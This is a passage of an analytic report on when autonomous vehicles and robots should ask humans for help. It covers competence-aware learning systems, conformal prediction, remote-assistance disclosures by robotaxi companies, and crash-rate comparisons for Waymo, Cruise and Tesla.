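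Whether that is an improvement depends on the weights given to human cost and task reward. The contextual system saved about 119 units of human cost and lost about 47 units of task reward. If task reward were weighted more than about 2.5 times as heavily, the original system's behaviour would score higher. For a drone, the loss is some fuel and a few poor photographs. If the task reward stood for avoided collisions, a less safe vehicle would score higher under the same calculation, unless a separate limit ruled it out.

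The second test simulated a delivery vehicle on eight routes. A local operator had a stable connection but could be busy with other vehicles. A second operator was always available, but over a connection that switched between stable and unstable. This operator answered requests for approval with a consistency of 80 per cent when the connection was stable and 70 per cent when it was unstable. The vehicle had to hand over control in school and pedestrian zones.

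The contextual system had the lowest average cost on every route. Its cost was between 1 and 19 per cent lower than the original system's, and about 12 per cent lower over all eight routes together. In a separate learning test, it asked for help about half as often. When the weather and time of day varied, it learned to use the least-cost level for all the actions it took, while the original system did so for as few as 70 per cent. These results measure cost, so they do not show whether the vehicle would have had fewer collisions.

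Both tests also let the planner see the operator's condition. This is realistic when the operator is busy or the connection is poor, which a fleet's software can detect, but less realistic when the operator is tired. A complete planner would combine this model's levels of autonomy with the hidden conditions used by Costen and colleagues. Mahmud and colleagues name this as future work.

Even such a planner could miss the kind of mistake made in Austin. Nothing in the NTSB's preliminary record suggests that the agent was tired, busy or badly connected. To allow for mistakes by agents who seem fit to answer, the planner needs the probability of a wrong answer when the signals are active and when they are not. A fleet operator can estimate both probabilities by sending its agents recorded scenes with known answers.

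## How the vehicle learns when it may act alone

The planner can only estimate the cost of human help if it can predict how people will respond to each manoeuvre. A competence-aware system learns to predict this while it drives. It starts with a small set of permitted autonomy levels, records how people respond, and requests more autonomy when it predicts that this would lower its costs.

### The learning loop

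The autonomy profile sets which levels of autonomy the vehicle may use at first. In the 2020 simulation of a blocked lane, Basich and colleagues initially allowed the vehicle only manual control and verified autonomy before it entered the oncoming lane. Once in that lane, it could use manual control or supervised autonomy, because stopping there to wait for an answer would be dangerous.

From this starting point, the vehicle repeats a cycle:

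1. The planner picks the cheapest combination of an action and a permitted level.
2. The vehicle acts at that level, and the person approves, refuses, overrides or does nothing.
3. The vehicle records the response, along with the state, the action and the level.
4. It updates the feedback profile, its estimate of how likely each response is.
5. It plans again with the new probabilities.
6. From time to time, it considers a level it may not yet use, and asks a person for permission to try it.

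The cycle gives the person little extra work, because the responses come from help the vehicle needed anyway.

In the parked truck example, passing alone carries a collision risk of 4 in 100,000. A vehicle with no feedback might estimate that the person will approve half its requests. Since it has to ask again after each refusal, it estimates the cost of verified autonomy at 4.20 dollars. If the person then approves eight requests in a row, a simple estimate that starts with one imaginary approval and one imaginary refusal puts the approval rate at 9 in 10, and the estimated cost falls to 2.42 dollars.

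In 2022, Basich and colleagues used a machine-learning model for this estimate, so a response in one state can change the prediction for similar states. The vehicle then needs less feedback, but this can be dangerous if the states only look similar. For that reason, they limited which states could share feedback in the 2020 simulation. Approval to edge out with an oncoming car far away did not change the prediction for a car at any other distance, but the vehicle could still apply what it learned on one single-lane road to another.

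### Asking before trying a new level

A vehicle has no feedback about levels of autonomy it has never used, so its estimates for them may be far off. If it predicts that a supervisor will override half of its passes, and each override costs 4 dollars, it estimates that supervised autonomy at the truck will cost 4.40 dollars. The true cost is 2.40 dollars if the supervisor hardly ever intervenes. A planner that always followed its current estimates would never correct this error.

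Learning systems usually deal with this problem by occasionally trying an option that seems worse. On a road, a random trial could cause a crash. Basich and colleagues therefore introduced gated exploration, in which the vehicle must get a person's permission before it tries a level outside its autonomy profile.

The vehicle considers only the levels it already has and those next to them, so it cannot jump from verified to unsupervised autonomy. It picks one at random, with cheaper levels more likely. If $q(l)$ is the estimated cost of level $l$, the 2022 article gives the basic probability as

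$$P(l) = \frac{e^{-q(l)}}{\sum_{k} e^{-q(k)}},$$

where the sum covers the levels under consideration. At the truck, these are manual control at 4.50 dollars, verified autonomy at 2.42 and supervised autonomy at 4.40. The vehicle picks supervised autonomy about 11 per cent of the time, and then asks for permission to use it. The result depends on the unit of cost. With the same costs in cents, the probability would be practically zero, and the vehicle would never ask. In their experiments, Basich and colleagues adjusted the rule so that a level becomes more likely each time the vehicle passes it over.

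If the person agrees, the vehicle adds the level to its profile for that state and action; otherwise, the profile stays the same. For example, a vehicle might learn that people rarely override it when it passes an obstacle by day, with a clear view and little traffic. It could then ask to pass obstacles unsupervised under the same conditions.

Basich and colleagues prove that a vehicle following this rule never gains a level that the person would not allow, provided it starts without any such level. They call this property level-safety. It is a narrow kind of safety, because a level counts as allowed if there is any chance at all that the person would permit it. Suppose a tired person mistakenly agrees to 5 per cent of requests for a dangerous level. After 20 requests, the vehicle has a

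$$1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 64\%$$

chance of having obtained the permission.

The rule for gated exploration also has no step that removes a level. The planner can still return to a lower level if it starts to predict overrides. But an unsupervised vehicle receives little or no feedback, so it has little chance to learn that the promotion was a mistake.

### The convergence theorem

Basich and colleagues also prove that the vehicle eventually operates at its competence, the least-cost level, in every situation. They call such a vehicle level-optimal. The result holds whatever the vehicle first assumed about the person, but it has several conditions:

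- The person is consistent, and usually gives the same response to the same request.
- The pattern of responses is stationary, meaning that it doesn't change over time.
- The vehicle keeps encountering every combination of state and action.
- A path of neighbouring levels leads from the starting profile to the least-cost level, and the person is willing to permit every level on it.

The proof has two parts. First, with enough responses from a fixed pattern, the feedback profile approaches the true probabilities, just as the share of heads approaches one half over many tosses of a fair coin. Second, gated exploration gives the vehicle some chance of reaching each level along the path. In the 2022 version, the vehicle stops exploring once it expects further feedback to make almost no difference to its choice.

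The vehicle may never reach unsupervised autonomy even if the person has no objection to it. At the truck, with a risk of 4 in 100,000, unsupervised autonomy costs 2.00 dollars, verified autonomy 2.20 and supervised autonomy 2.40. A person who dislikes supervising may refuse every request for supervised autonomy. The vehicle can then never request unsupervised autonomy, so it stays with verification at an extra 20 cents per pass. In this example, staying with verification also keeps the collision risk ten times lower.

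Good planning can conflict with the third condition. A vehicle that avoids the town centre because it needs too much help there also stops collecting feedback about it. The theorem describes what happens as the number of responses grows without limit, but it doesn't estimate how many responses a rare situation will need.

People's responses also change as they get to know a vehicle. Basich and colleagues expect them to settle as long as the vehicle's abilities stay fixed, and suggest a training phase to speed this up. A company that changes its driving software every few weeks would keep restarting that process.

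The loop updates the probabilities of human responses and the results of human driving, but not the vehicle's model of its own driving, which Basich and colleagues assume to be complete from the start. Suppose engineers set the risk of passing the truck at 1 in 100,000 when it is really 1 in 10,000. The vehicle calculates a cost of $0.50 for passing alone and $2.05 for passing with approval. It can meet every condition of the theorem and settle on unsupervised autonomy, although the true costs are $5.00 and $2.50.

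### The 2020 experiments

Basich and colleagues tested the loop in two simulated settings. In the first, a delivery robot crossed a campus with crosswalks and doors. Some crosswalks had poor visibility, which the robot's model did not include. Doors came in three colours, whose meaning varied by building. At first, the robot could use only manual control and verified autonomy at each obstacle.

In one version, the robot made the same delivery every time. The table shows how often it used each level.

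| Level | At the start | Delivery 25 | Delivery 100 | Delivery 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupervised | 41.7% | 12.5% | 81.8% | 87.5% |
| Supervised | 0% | 50.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Verified | 45.8% | 12.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Manual | 12.5% | 25.0% | 18.2% | 12.5% |

Requests for approval fell from 45.8 per cent of actions to none. The share of manual actions was the same at the end as at the start, so the robot had replaced approval with unsupervised driving but still left the hardest parts to a person. It used supervised autonomy only temporarily, for half of all actions at delivery 25 and for none at delivery 100.

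The robot needed about 275 feedback signals to use the least-cost level in nearly all the states it could still reach. Over the whole campus, the share of states where it did so stayed at about 90 per cent, because the robot no longer visited many of the other states. In a second version, the start and destination changed with every delivery, and the share over the whole campus reached nearly 100 per cent after about 450 deliveries and 375 signals. The varied trips taught the robot about places it never visited when the delivery was fixed.

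In the second setting, the blocked lane, the vehicle had to deal with oncoming cars it might not see and a car behind that could move up and stop it from reversing. It needed fewer than 60 feedback signals, most of them from the first 20 attempts, to reach the least-cost level in almost 90 per cent of states. By the end, it passed the obstacle entirely in unsupervised autonomy and received no more feedback.

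Basich and colleagues repeated the blocked-lane test in 2022 with a stricter gate. The vehicle needed slightly more than 100 signals to use the least-cost level in every state it could reach. They also varied the person's consistency in their route-planning simulation. A person who responded randomly 20 per cent of the time had to give about twice as many signals as one who did so 10 per cent of the time or never. A person who started at 60 per cent consistency and improved by 10 percentage points per trip had to give hardly more signals than a consistent one. But that person became fully consistent after four trips, which is fast for somebody getting used to a self-driving car.

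### What the experiments measured

The experiments measured the share of states in which the vehicle used the least-cost level, the cost of each trip and the number of feedback signals. Basich and colleagues developed the system in four papers between 2020 and 2022, none of which reports the number of collisions.

One result reflects collisions indirectly. In the 2022 blocked-lane test, Basich and colleagues give a crash what they call a very high cost, and report the average cost over 1,000 simulated passes. A falling average suggests that crashes were not becoming common. However, even 1,000 passes without a crash would show, with 95 per cent confidence, only that the crash rate was below about 3 in 1,000. The least-cost planner passes the truck alone only if the rate is below 4.4 in 100,000.

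The simulated people also made the task easier than it would be on a road. In the 2022 test, the person overrode "go" whenever the oncoming lane was out of view, or when an oncoming car had not given way. Going is dangerous in these situations, so the test's design made a lack of overrides good evidence that going was safe. The vehicle also had an accurate model of how oncoming cars behave.

In 2022, the simulation answered requests for a new level automatically. It granted unsupervised autonomy if the estimated chance of an override was below 5 per cent for the blocked lane, or below 15 per cent for route planning. The limit for route planning had to be loose enough to tolerate random responses. Someone who responds at random 20 per cent of the time, choosing equally between overriding and doing nothing, overrides 10 per cent of good manoeuvres.

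The best level in these 2022 tests was always either manual control or unsupervised autonomy. The tests therefore don't show whether a vehicle would learn to keep asking for approval where that is the best choice, as it is in the original truck example.

### Looking for what the person notices

A person's answers may depend on something the vehicle's model leaves out. Basich and colleagues give the example of a robot that can push doors open but cannot pull them. If its model doesn't distinguish between the two, a person who approves every push door and refuses every pull door appears to answer at random. The robot still converges on the least-cost level for "doors" as a single category, but that level may be manual control, even for doors it can push.

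State refinement addresses this problem by adding features to the planner. The planner uses only some of the features that the vehicle's sensors record, because each added feature multiplies the number of states. *Improving Competence for Reliable Autonomy* describes how the system chooses which unused feature to add. The system looks for a situation it has met often, at least 30 times in the experiments, but in which it still cannot predict the response. It then searches for unused features that correlate with the responses and trains a new feedback profile with the most promising one. If the new profile is clearly better at predicting responses in a separate set of data, the planner adopts the feature.

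In a simulation with a fixed delivery, a robot without this method used the least-cost level in fewer than 40 per cent of the states it visited. With the method, that share was over 40 percentage points higher, and the robot needed over 100 fewer signals. But it found no missing feature for crosswalks, because its route included only one crosswalk and it had no others to compare.

In 2021, Basich and colleagues ran 200 simulated deliveries with changing destinations, and the robot found all four missing features: the size of a door, how it opened, the visibility at a crosswalk and the time of day. It did so despite misleading clues the researchers had added, such as a building where the colour of each door matched its size.

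The robot could not measure the number of pedestrians, so it used the time of day as a substitute. But a robot that has learned that evenings are quiet would be wrong on the evening of a football match. *Improving Competence for Reliable Autonomy* warns that such a substitute may mislead the system in places where the correlation doesn't hold.

Basich and colleagues also tried the method on a small wheeled robot, a TurtleBot3. At first, the robot took the shortest route and needed a person to open a pull door. After it added door type to its model, it avoided that door but tried another pull door, because it had not yet learned that door type was the reason for the refusals. It eventually took a longer route with only push doors.

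In the 2022 article, Basich and colleagues simulated drivers with different habits. A "cautious" driver took over in snow, or in rain at night. A "conscientious" driver took over when the vehicle kept traffic waiting behind it, and a "rushed" driver took over when the vehicle waited too long. At the blocked lane, the vehicle with state refinement learned the right level for all or nearly all of the states it visited, with fewer than 50 signals for each driver. Without refinement, it settled on manual control in many situations where it could have driven itself.

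The method finds differences in how people respond, which may not match differences in risk. In the earlier example, passing a truck at dusk is ten times as risky as in daylight. The vehicle can learn that light matters if the person refuses at dusk and approves by day, but it can't learn this from the responses if the person approves both.

The conscientious driver shows that feedback can even discourage safe behaviour. Basich and colleagues write that a driver under social pressure may override a vehicle that is safely waiting for an oncoming car. In the earlier example, waiting behind the truck cost 1.25 dollars on average, at 25 cents for each quarter of a minute and an 80 per cent chance of having to wait again. Now suppose that in each quarter of a minute there is a 50 per cent chance that the driver loses patience and passes manually, at a cost of 4.50 dollars. The expected cost of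 waiting becomes

$$V = 0.25 + 0.5 \times 4.50 + 0.5 \times 0.8\,V, \qquad \text{so} \qquad V \approx 4.17 \text{ dollars.}$$

Passing with approval is now cheaper, at 2.50 dollars. The vehicle has correctly learned that its driver is impatient, so it stops waiting and uses the oncoming lane.

### The prototype vehicle

The only road data in these papers comes from a prototype vehicle with two safety drivers, and Basich and colleagues describe the data as preliminary. The vehicle either drove under supervision or handed over control completely. The driver could override the vehicle by braking or accelerating while it was driving itself. The researchers calculated how strongly each of 11 features in the vehicle's model correlated with each type of override.

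They concluded that no single feedback profile fits everybody, because the drivers responded to different features. They also write that no feature had a correlation stronger than 0.4, which suggested to them that the model lacked some of what the drivers were reacting to. However, their table of results lists two stronger correlations for the second driver, −0.41 and −0.55. Still, a correlation of −0.55 accounts for only about 30 per cent of the variation in one type of override, so the model probably did leave out something important.

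The article concludes from the prototype that even experts find it hard to specify a complete model for real roads. The published data do not cover how the vehicle's collision risk changed as it learned, or whether the drivers' overrides prevented any crashes.

### How much sixty approvals can show

Suppose a vehicle passes the truck 60 times under supervision and nobody overrides it. The earlier calculation for miles without a fatal crash also applies to overrides. If an event doesn't occur in $n$ trials, we can be 95 per cent confident that its rate is below about $3/n$, which statisticians call the rule of three. Sixty passes therefore show only that people override fewer than about 1 pass in 20.

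To show that the override rate is below 1 in 10,000, the vehicle needs about 30,000 passes without an override. If it meets one parked truck every 1,000 miles, 60 passes take 60,000 miles, or about five years for a private car that covers 12,000 miles a year. At the same rate, 30,000 passes take 30 million miles. A fleet that drives four million miles a week could cover that distance in less than two months. But its feedback would come from many people with different habits, and the theorem assumes one consistent person.

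The experiments provide even less evidence, because the vehicle's signals are spread over many situations. In the 2022 blocked-lane test, a state combines five positions of the vehicle, five possibilities for the oncoming car and whether that car has given way. With three actions, there are up to 150 combinations of state and action. The vehicle learned from slightly more than 100 signals, fewer than one per combination. That is far too few to measure a rare danger, but it is enough when a simulated person follows a fixed rule, because one or two answers reveal the rule and the model can apply it to similar states.

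An override rate also has to be converted to a collision rate. Suppose the vehicle may pass unsupervised once its override rate is below 5 per cent, as in the 2022 simulation. At that rate, the collision risk is below the break-even value of 4.4 in 100,000 only if fewer than about 1 in 1,100 overridden passes would have ended in a crash without the override. That might be true if the supervisor often brakes unnecessarily, but the fraction would be far too low for a supervisor who intervenes only in an emergency.

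### When trust looks like competence

In the 2022 article, Basich and colleagues write that the system is "only as competent as the human authority believes it to be". A person who underestimates the vehicle gives it unnecessary help. Overestimating it is more dangerous, because the vehicle may attempt manoeuvres it cannot perform safely.

State refinement relies on Basich and colleagues' assumption that the person understands the vehicle well enough to prevent any action it cannot perform successfully. They suggest that training and standard criteria for feedback can help. But the earlier evidence on vigilance suggests that even a well-trained supervisor becomes less likely to notice problems during a long, uneventful watch.

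Suppose that 10 in every 1,000 supervised passes call for an override. An alert supervisor catches 80 per cent of these, so the vehicle records 8 overrides. As the supervisor's attention fades, the share caught falls to 40 per cent and the vehicle records 4. If the limit for unsupervised autonomy is 5 overrides per 1,000 passes, the vehicle now qualifies, although its driving has not changed and the number of missed problems has tripled from 2 to 6.

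Better driving and a less attentive supervisor both reduce overrides, so a fleet operator needs evidence beyond the data the vehicle collects to tell them apart. The operator could show supervisors recorded scenes with known answers, or have a second reviewer check a random sample of passes that nobody overrode. It could also keep checking some passes after a vehicle moves to unsupervised autonomy. If a fleet makes 4,000 such passes a week, checking 1 per cent gives 40 responses a week. That is enough to notice a new fault that affects one pass in ten, but far too few to notice a tenfold rise in a risk of 1 in 100,000.

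*Improving Competence for Reliable Autonomy* also proposes, for future work, letting people respond that they don't know. At present, someone who cannot see the oncoming lane on the screen still has to approve or refuse, and an unsure "yes" counts as much in the feedback profile as a confident one.

Another option is to base the decision on results. Basich and colleagues describe a system by Chiou and colleagues (2021) that changes a robot's level of autonomy by comparing its observed performance with an expert's expected performance. The comparison doesn't depend on the person's opinion. On the road, however, avoiding collisions matters most, and collisions are too rare for a quick comparison.

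### Asking under a budget or with a guarantee

A fleet could also decide when to ask for help without learning what people will approve. One way is to limit the number of requests and reserve them for the riskiest cases. In the earlier example of a failure predictor, one pass in ten was hard. If the predictor ranked passes perfectly by risk and operators could take over every hard one, the average collision risk would be 1 in 100,000. If they could take over only half of the hard passes, it would be 5.5 in 100,000. A limit on requests therefore controls the operators' workload but lets the collision risk vary.

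Conformal prediction does the opposite. It is a statistical method that turns a model's uncertain output into a set of plausible answers, and it controls how often the set leaves out the correct one. If $y$ is the correct answer and $C(x)$ is the set for a scene $x$, then

$$P\big(y \in C(x)\big) \ge 1-\alpha,$$

where the user chooses the error rate $\alpha$. The vehicle acts alone if the set contains one answer and asks if it contains more.

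At the truck, the possible answers are "clear" and "car coming". Engineers collect 999 scenes in which they know the correct answer and record the probability the software gave it in each. For an error rate of 1 per cent, they rank these probabilities from highest to lowest and use the 990th as the cutoff. If this cutoff is 5 per cent, the set includes every answer to which the software gives at least 5 per cent. When the software gives "clear" 97 per cent, "car coming" gets only 3 per cent and is excluded, so the vehicle can go. When it gives "clear" 90 per cent, both answers remain and the vehicle asks for help.

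*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) applied this idea to robots that follow spoken or written instructions. A language model proposes several next steps, and the robot asks a person to choose if more than one remains plausible.

This method learns from correct answers, rather than from a supervisor's approvals as a competence-aware system does. A vehicle that edges out can often detect whether a car was coming, so a supervisor who approves too readily does not distort the data. But the guarantee needs a lot of data when the permitted error rate $\alpha$ is low. It requires at least $1/\alpha - 1$ scenes, or 9,999 for an error rate of 1 in 10,000.

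If one missed car in ten leads to a collision, a collision risk of 4.4 in 100,000 corresponds to an error rate of 4.4 in 10,000. Conformal prediction then needs about 2,250 scenes. The rule of three would require about 6,750 scenes without an error. It requires more because it gives 95 per cent confidence about the software being tested, while the conformal guarantee holds only on average over the possible samples of scenes. With the minimum number of scenes, the worst mistake in the sample sets the threshold. If the software once assigned 99.9 per cent confidence to the lane being clear when a car was coming, the vehicle has to ask whenever its confidence is 99.9 per cent or lower.

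The guarantee is also an average over all passes, so the overall error rate could meet the limit even if errors were much more common at dusk than by day. The guarantee holds only if new scenes resemble the collected ones, so a software update or a move to another city can invalidate it.

*AURA*, the pavement-robot study, takes a third approach and leaves the decision to the operator. The robot follows its route until a person steps in with a short instruction. Ma and colleagues trained their system on human-operated drives, including 50 hours of their own recordings. They report that it reduced the frequency of these takeovers by more than 44 per cent under similar takeover conditions, and that its path error when following instructions was at least 15 per cent smaller than the baselines'. The results show that better software and a better interface can save operators a lot of work. But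 takeovers, like overrides, also become less frequent when operators are more tolerant or less attentive.

| Method | When a person helps | What the method limits |
|---|---|---|
| Competence-aware system | When help lowers the expected cost | The levels the vehicle may use |
| Fixed budget | In the riskiest share of cases | The amount of help |
| Conformal prediction | When more than one answer is plausible | The average error rate |
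| Ma and colleagues | When the operator decides to step in | Neither the amount of help nor the error rate |

A fleet could combine these methods by using conformal prediction to set part of the autonomy profile. Whenever the prediction set for the oncoming lane contained both answers, the profile would exclude unsupervised autonomy, and the planner would choose the cheapest remaining level. The supervisor's approvals would still affect the estimated cost of help, but they would not allow the vehicle to pass alone when its software could not confirm that the lane was clear.

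## What deployed fleets show

Companies that run driverless vehicles decide when those vehicles should request help, and their records could show whether requesting it less often makes the driving more dangerous. However, the companies have published little about when their vehicles request help, and the published crash statistics don't measure how the frequency of requests affects safety.

### What the companies keep private

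In February 2026, Senator Edward J. Markey asked seven companies how often their vehicles call on remote staff, and how often the staff's response changes what the vehicle does. All seven declined to say how often staff intervene, according to his office. Waymo called the figures trade secrets. May Mobility objected that numbers from different companies aren't comparable, and Aurora wrote only that the frequency varies.

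The companies' letters describe in general terms when a vehicle requests help. May Mobility's staff suggest or approve choices that may take the vehicle outside its "pre-approved driving behavior", which sounds much like an autonomy profile. Motional's vehicle stops and sends a proposed plan for an agent to approve, which is close to verified autonomy. Waymo's vehicles may request more context even when they could confidently proceed.

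None of the seven letters contains a decision rule, such as a numerical penalty for requesting help or a collision probability below which the vehicle proceeds without it. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether any of these fleets weighs the drawbacks of requesting help against the risk of a crash, as a competence-aware system does.

Motional came closest to giving a rate of remote interactions. In 2022, about 90 per cent of its remote interactions helped vehicles past unusual stationary obstacles, and by March 2026 that share had dropped to about 6 per cent. These shares don't measure how often vehicles needed help. Suppose Motional's vehicles made 100 requests over some distance in 2022, 90 of them about obstacles. If the number of other requests stayed at 10, the total over the same distance has fallen to about 11. If the total stayed at 100, other requests have risen from 10 to 94.

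The senator's office regards the rate as a measure of how autonomous the vehicles are. Waymo replied that the raw number is "not material" because its software resolves most requests before an agent answers. Waymo is right that the number of requests alone is little guide to safety, since a cautious vehicle may send many requests and seldom need the answers. But this is a reason to publish more detail, such as how many requests people answered and how many answers changed the vehicle's plan.

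### The crash record

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, compared driverless vehicles with human drivers in *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a preprint submitted to a journal. The researchers used the crash reports that companies must file with NHTSA, the US road safety agency. Until 2025, companies had to report even slight contacts that most drivers would not report to the police. The researchers therefore read the description of each incident and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it. They classed 159 of the 736 incidents from 2021 to 2024 as certain or possible police reports.

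Waymo's driverless vehicles had 64 of these crashes in about 50 million miles. That is 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers in the same areas and years, excluding motorways. Waymo's rate was therefore 68 per cent lower, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 60 to 75 per cent. The reduction ranged from 76 per cent in Phoenix to 35 per cent in San Francisco, except in Austin, where Waymo's rate was 3 per cent higher but was based on only two crashes.

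Some of the results rest on very few events. Waymo's vehicles had three crashes with cyclists, a rate 1.19 times that of human drivers, but the uncertainty interval runs from 0.38 to 3.69. They had no fatal crashes. A fleet with the human rate of fatal crashes in this study would have had about 1.1 on average, and a 33 per cent chance of none.

Waymo's own researchers published the latest peer-reviewed comparison, which covers 56.7 million miles, in *Traffic Injury Prevention*. According to Waymo, it found 96 per cent fewer intersection crashes with injuries than the human benchmark, and 92 per cent fewer crashes that injured pedestrians. Waymo has since reported 220.6 million driverless miles through March 2026, with 94 per cent fewer crashes causing serious injury or death and 82 per cent fewer causing any injury. Through the end of June, it reported more than 270 million miles and the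 same 82 per cent reduction in injury crashes.

Insurance claims offer another measure, because they do not depend on anyone calling the police. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports a comparison by Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re over 25.3 million Waymo miles. Injury claims were 92 per cent less frequent than for human drivers overall, and 90 per cent less frequent than for people driving the latest generation of cars.

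| Analysis | Miles (millions) | Outcome | Reduction against human drivers | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teoh and colleagues (preprint) | 50 | Police-reportable crashes | 68% | 60–75% |
| Teoh and colleagues (preprint) | 50 | Crashes with non-fatal injury | 81% | 68–89% |
| Waymo and Swiss Re | 25.3 | Injury claims | 92% | – |
| Waymo, to March 2026 | 220.6 | Any injury | 82% | 79–85% |
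| Waymo, to March 2026 | 220.6 | Serious injury or death | 94% | 83–99% |

The intervals in the last two rows are calculated from Waymo's crash counts, assuming the human rate is exact. The last interval is wide because it is based on about three crashes, compared with the roughly 50 that the benchmark predicts.

The human crash rate is far from exact, though. For injury crashes in San Francisco, Waymo uses a benchmark of 7.25 per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues use 1.27. Waymo raises its benchmark to allow for unreported injury crashes, which explains a factor of only about 1.5, and gives more weight to the parts of the city where its vehicles drive most. The two analyses also define their areas and crashes differently. Both find that Waymo's vehicles crash less, by 90 per cent and 76 per cent respectively, but anyone who relies on one benchmark will be too sure of the size of the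 advantage.

Empty vehicles also make the injury figures harder to interpret. Nobody was inside the Waymo in 31 of the 64 crashes, so there were fewer people to hurt. A smaller share of driverless crashes than of human-driven ones injures someone, and Jang (2026) estimates that empty vehicles account for about 42 per cent of that gap. The estimate comes from *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, a preprint that covers every company filing federal reports. Fewer injuries are a real benefit, but the part of the reduction that comes from empty cars isn't evidence of better driving.

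### Why crash rates do not isolate the decision to ask

A fleet's crash rate reflects the driving software, the remote staff, the streets the company has chosen and the conditions in which it suspends service. The rate alone doesn't show how much each contributes. A fleet whose remote staff prevented half of all crashes could have the same rate as one with better software and staff who prevented none.

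A change in one manoeuvre barely affects a fleet's crash rate. In the parked-truck example, at the original risks and one truck every 1,000 miles, a fleet that stopped asking would add only 0.09 crashes per million miles. The interval Teoh and colleagues report for Waymo's true rate runs from about 1.0 to 1.6, so a change that small would be undetectable.

Comparing companies does not help much either. Only Waymo publishes its driverless mileage, and IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) concludes that nobody can know the others' crash rates. Federal crash reports also obscure the role of remote staff. For a driverless vehicle, Waymo enters "none" as the type of operator, although it uses remote assistance. Cruise, the robotaxi company that General Motors owned, entered "remote". Jang found that the crashes marked "none" from 2021 to 2024 include 455 Waymo incidents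 and only one from another company. An analyst who took the labels literally might think they separate vehicles with human backup from those without, but they mainly reflect how Waymo and Cruise filled in the form.

Jang examines the types of crash that occur rather than their number, so the analysis does not need mileage. The share of crashes in which one vehicle turns across another's path is 0.23 to 0.46 times as large for driverless vehicles as for human drivers. In serious rear-end crashes, the driverless vehicle hit the car in front about 12 times for every 100 times that another vehicle hit it from behind. A language model classified the crashes from the companies' descriptions, and it was correct in only 74 per cent of the cases that could be checked. The rear-end result does not depend on these classifications because it uses the coded fields in the reports.

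Jang found that in sideswipes between vehicles travelling in the same direction, the driverless vehicle was stationary at impact in 65 per cent of cases, against 6 per cent for human-driven vehicles in the same position. A vehicle that stops and asks for help would add to the driverless figure, but so would one that stops for a pedestrian or a passenger. The federal reports have no field for whether the vehicle was waiting for an answer, so the finding does not show how often asking for help contributed to these crashes.

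### Cruise in 2023

Cruise did publish a rate, telling the broadcaster CNBC in November 2023 that its vehicles started a remote assistance session every four to five miles. Kyle Vogt, then its chief executive, wrote on the forum Hacker News that staff were assisting the vehicles 2 to 4 per cent of the time. He added that this was already so low that reducing it further would save little money, especially since human review was useful in some situations.

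Here an operator openly gave cost as a reason for how much human help its fleet used. Cost was a reason to keep the people, because engineers gain little by removing help that is already cheap. However, Vogt was explaining the company's priorities and did not describe how a vehicle decided when to ask for help.

The disclosure came a month after the crash that ended Cruise's driverless service. In San Francisco on 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise vehicle, which struck her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. Cruise withdrew its driverless vehicles by the end of October.

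The vehicle dragged the pedestrian during a fallback manoeuvre that it started on its own. If it had needed a person's approval to move after a collision, someone might have noticed that the pedestrian was underneath. But requiring approval would also leave other vehicles stopped in traffic after minor bumps. Waymo told the senator that it designs its vehicles to pull over after they detect a collision, whether or not an agent has confirmed it. A planner could weigh the danger of moving against the danger of staying in traffic, but only if its states distinguish a collision with a car from one with a person who may still be under the vehicle.

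Cruise's crash record cannot show whether its request rate was too low. Teoh and colleagues count 41 driverless Cruise crashes that were possibly serious enough for a police report, but they lack the mileage needed to calculate a crash rate. The service also stopped too soon after the disclosure for anyone to observe the effect of changing the request rate.

### Waymo's falling request rate

Waymo wrote to the senator that software improvements have "materially reduced" the number of requests per mile. It expects the rate to keep falling and its staffing to change accordingly. Lower staffing would save money, but Waymo attributes the change to better driving and doesn't give cost as a reason.

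Waymo gave no figure for the reduction, and we can't infer one from its staffing. If its vehicles requested help as often as Cruise's did, they would make 800,000 to a million requests over four million miles a week. The roughly 70 agents on duty would have 42 to 53 seconds for each. Waymo says an interaction typically lasts only seconds, so its staffing is consistent with Cruise's rate or a much lower one.

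The crash record did not obviously worsen as requests became rarer. In the IIHS data, Waymo's rate fell from 1.75 police-reportable crashes per million miles in 2023 to 1.18 in 2024. The drop could easily be due to chance, since there were only 16 crashes in 2023, and the mix of cities also changed.

Even a real improvement in safety would not show whether the vehicles should ask for help less often. Suppose better software prevents 20 crashes a year, but the vehicles cause two by going ahead alone more often. The total falls by 18, and Waymo can truthfully report fewer requests and fewer crashes. It could also have prevented those two crashes if the vehicles had kept asking for help in the situations where they occurred. Whether that would have been worth the staff time depends on figures that only Waymo has.

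After the San Francisco outage, Waymo began to adjust how readily its vehicles request confirmation, which may provide a clearer test. Because the company changed the rule itself, it could compare similar junctions before and after the update, but it has not published such a comparison.

### Tesla's monitors and remote drivers

Tesla opened its robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025 with an employee in the front passenger seat to monitor the driving. In January 2026, Elon Musk announced that some of the Austin cars had begun to drive without a monitor. Those cars moved from something like supervised autonomy to unsupervised autonomy, with remote help when the software or a passenger requests it.

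An employee in every car costs about as much as a driver, so removing the monitors saves money. In its letter to the senator, sent two months after the announcement, Tesla did not discuss the monitors, the reason for removing them or the evidence that would justify it.

According to the letter, staff first try other measures, such as advising the vehicle, changing its route or nudging it a short distance. If these fail, an operator can drive the car remotely, but can take control only when it is moving at 2 miles an hour or less. The car's software must grant access, and it limits the operator to 10 miles an hour. Tesla says this lets it move a badly placed vehicle promptly, without waiting for a first responder or its own field staff. A planner would count the shorter delay as a smaller penalty for manual control.

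The speed limit reduces the harm a mistake can do, but a car travelling at 10 miles an hour still covers 4.5 metres a second and can injure a pedestrian. The risk of remote driving should be compared with the risk of leaving the car where it is until somebody arrives. Remote driving may well be safer if the car is blocking a fast road, and more dangerous if it is beside a crowded pavement.

Outsiders cannot easily judge how removing the monitors has affected crashes, because Tesla does not publish the driverless mileage needed to calculate a rate. The IIHS study ends before the service began. A small fleet would also need time to produce useful evidence. At the human crash rate for Austin, cars without monitors would average about 1.7 police-reported crashes in 500,000 miles, with an 18 per cent chance of having none.

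### The data a test would need

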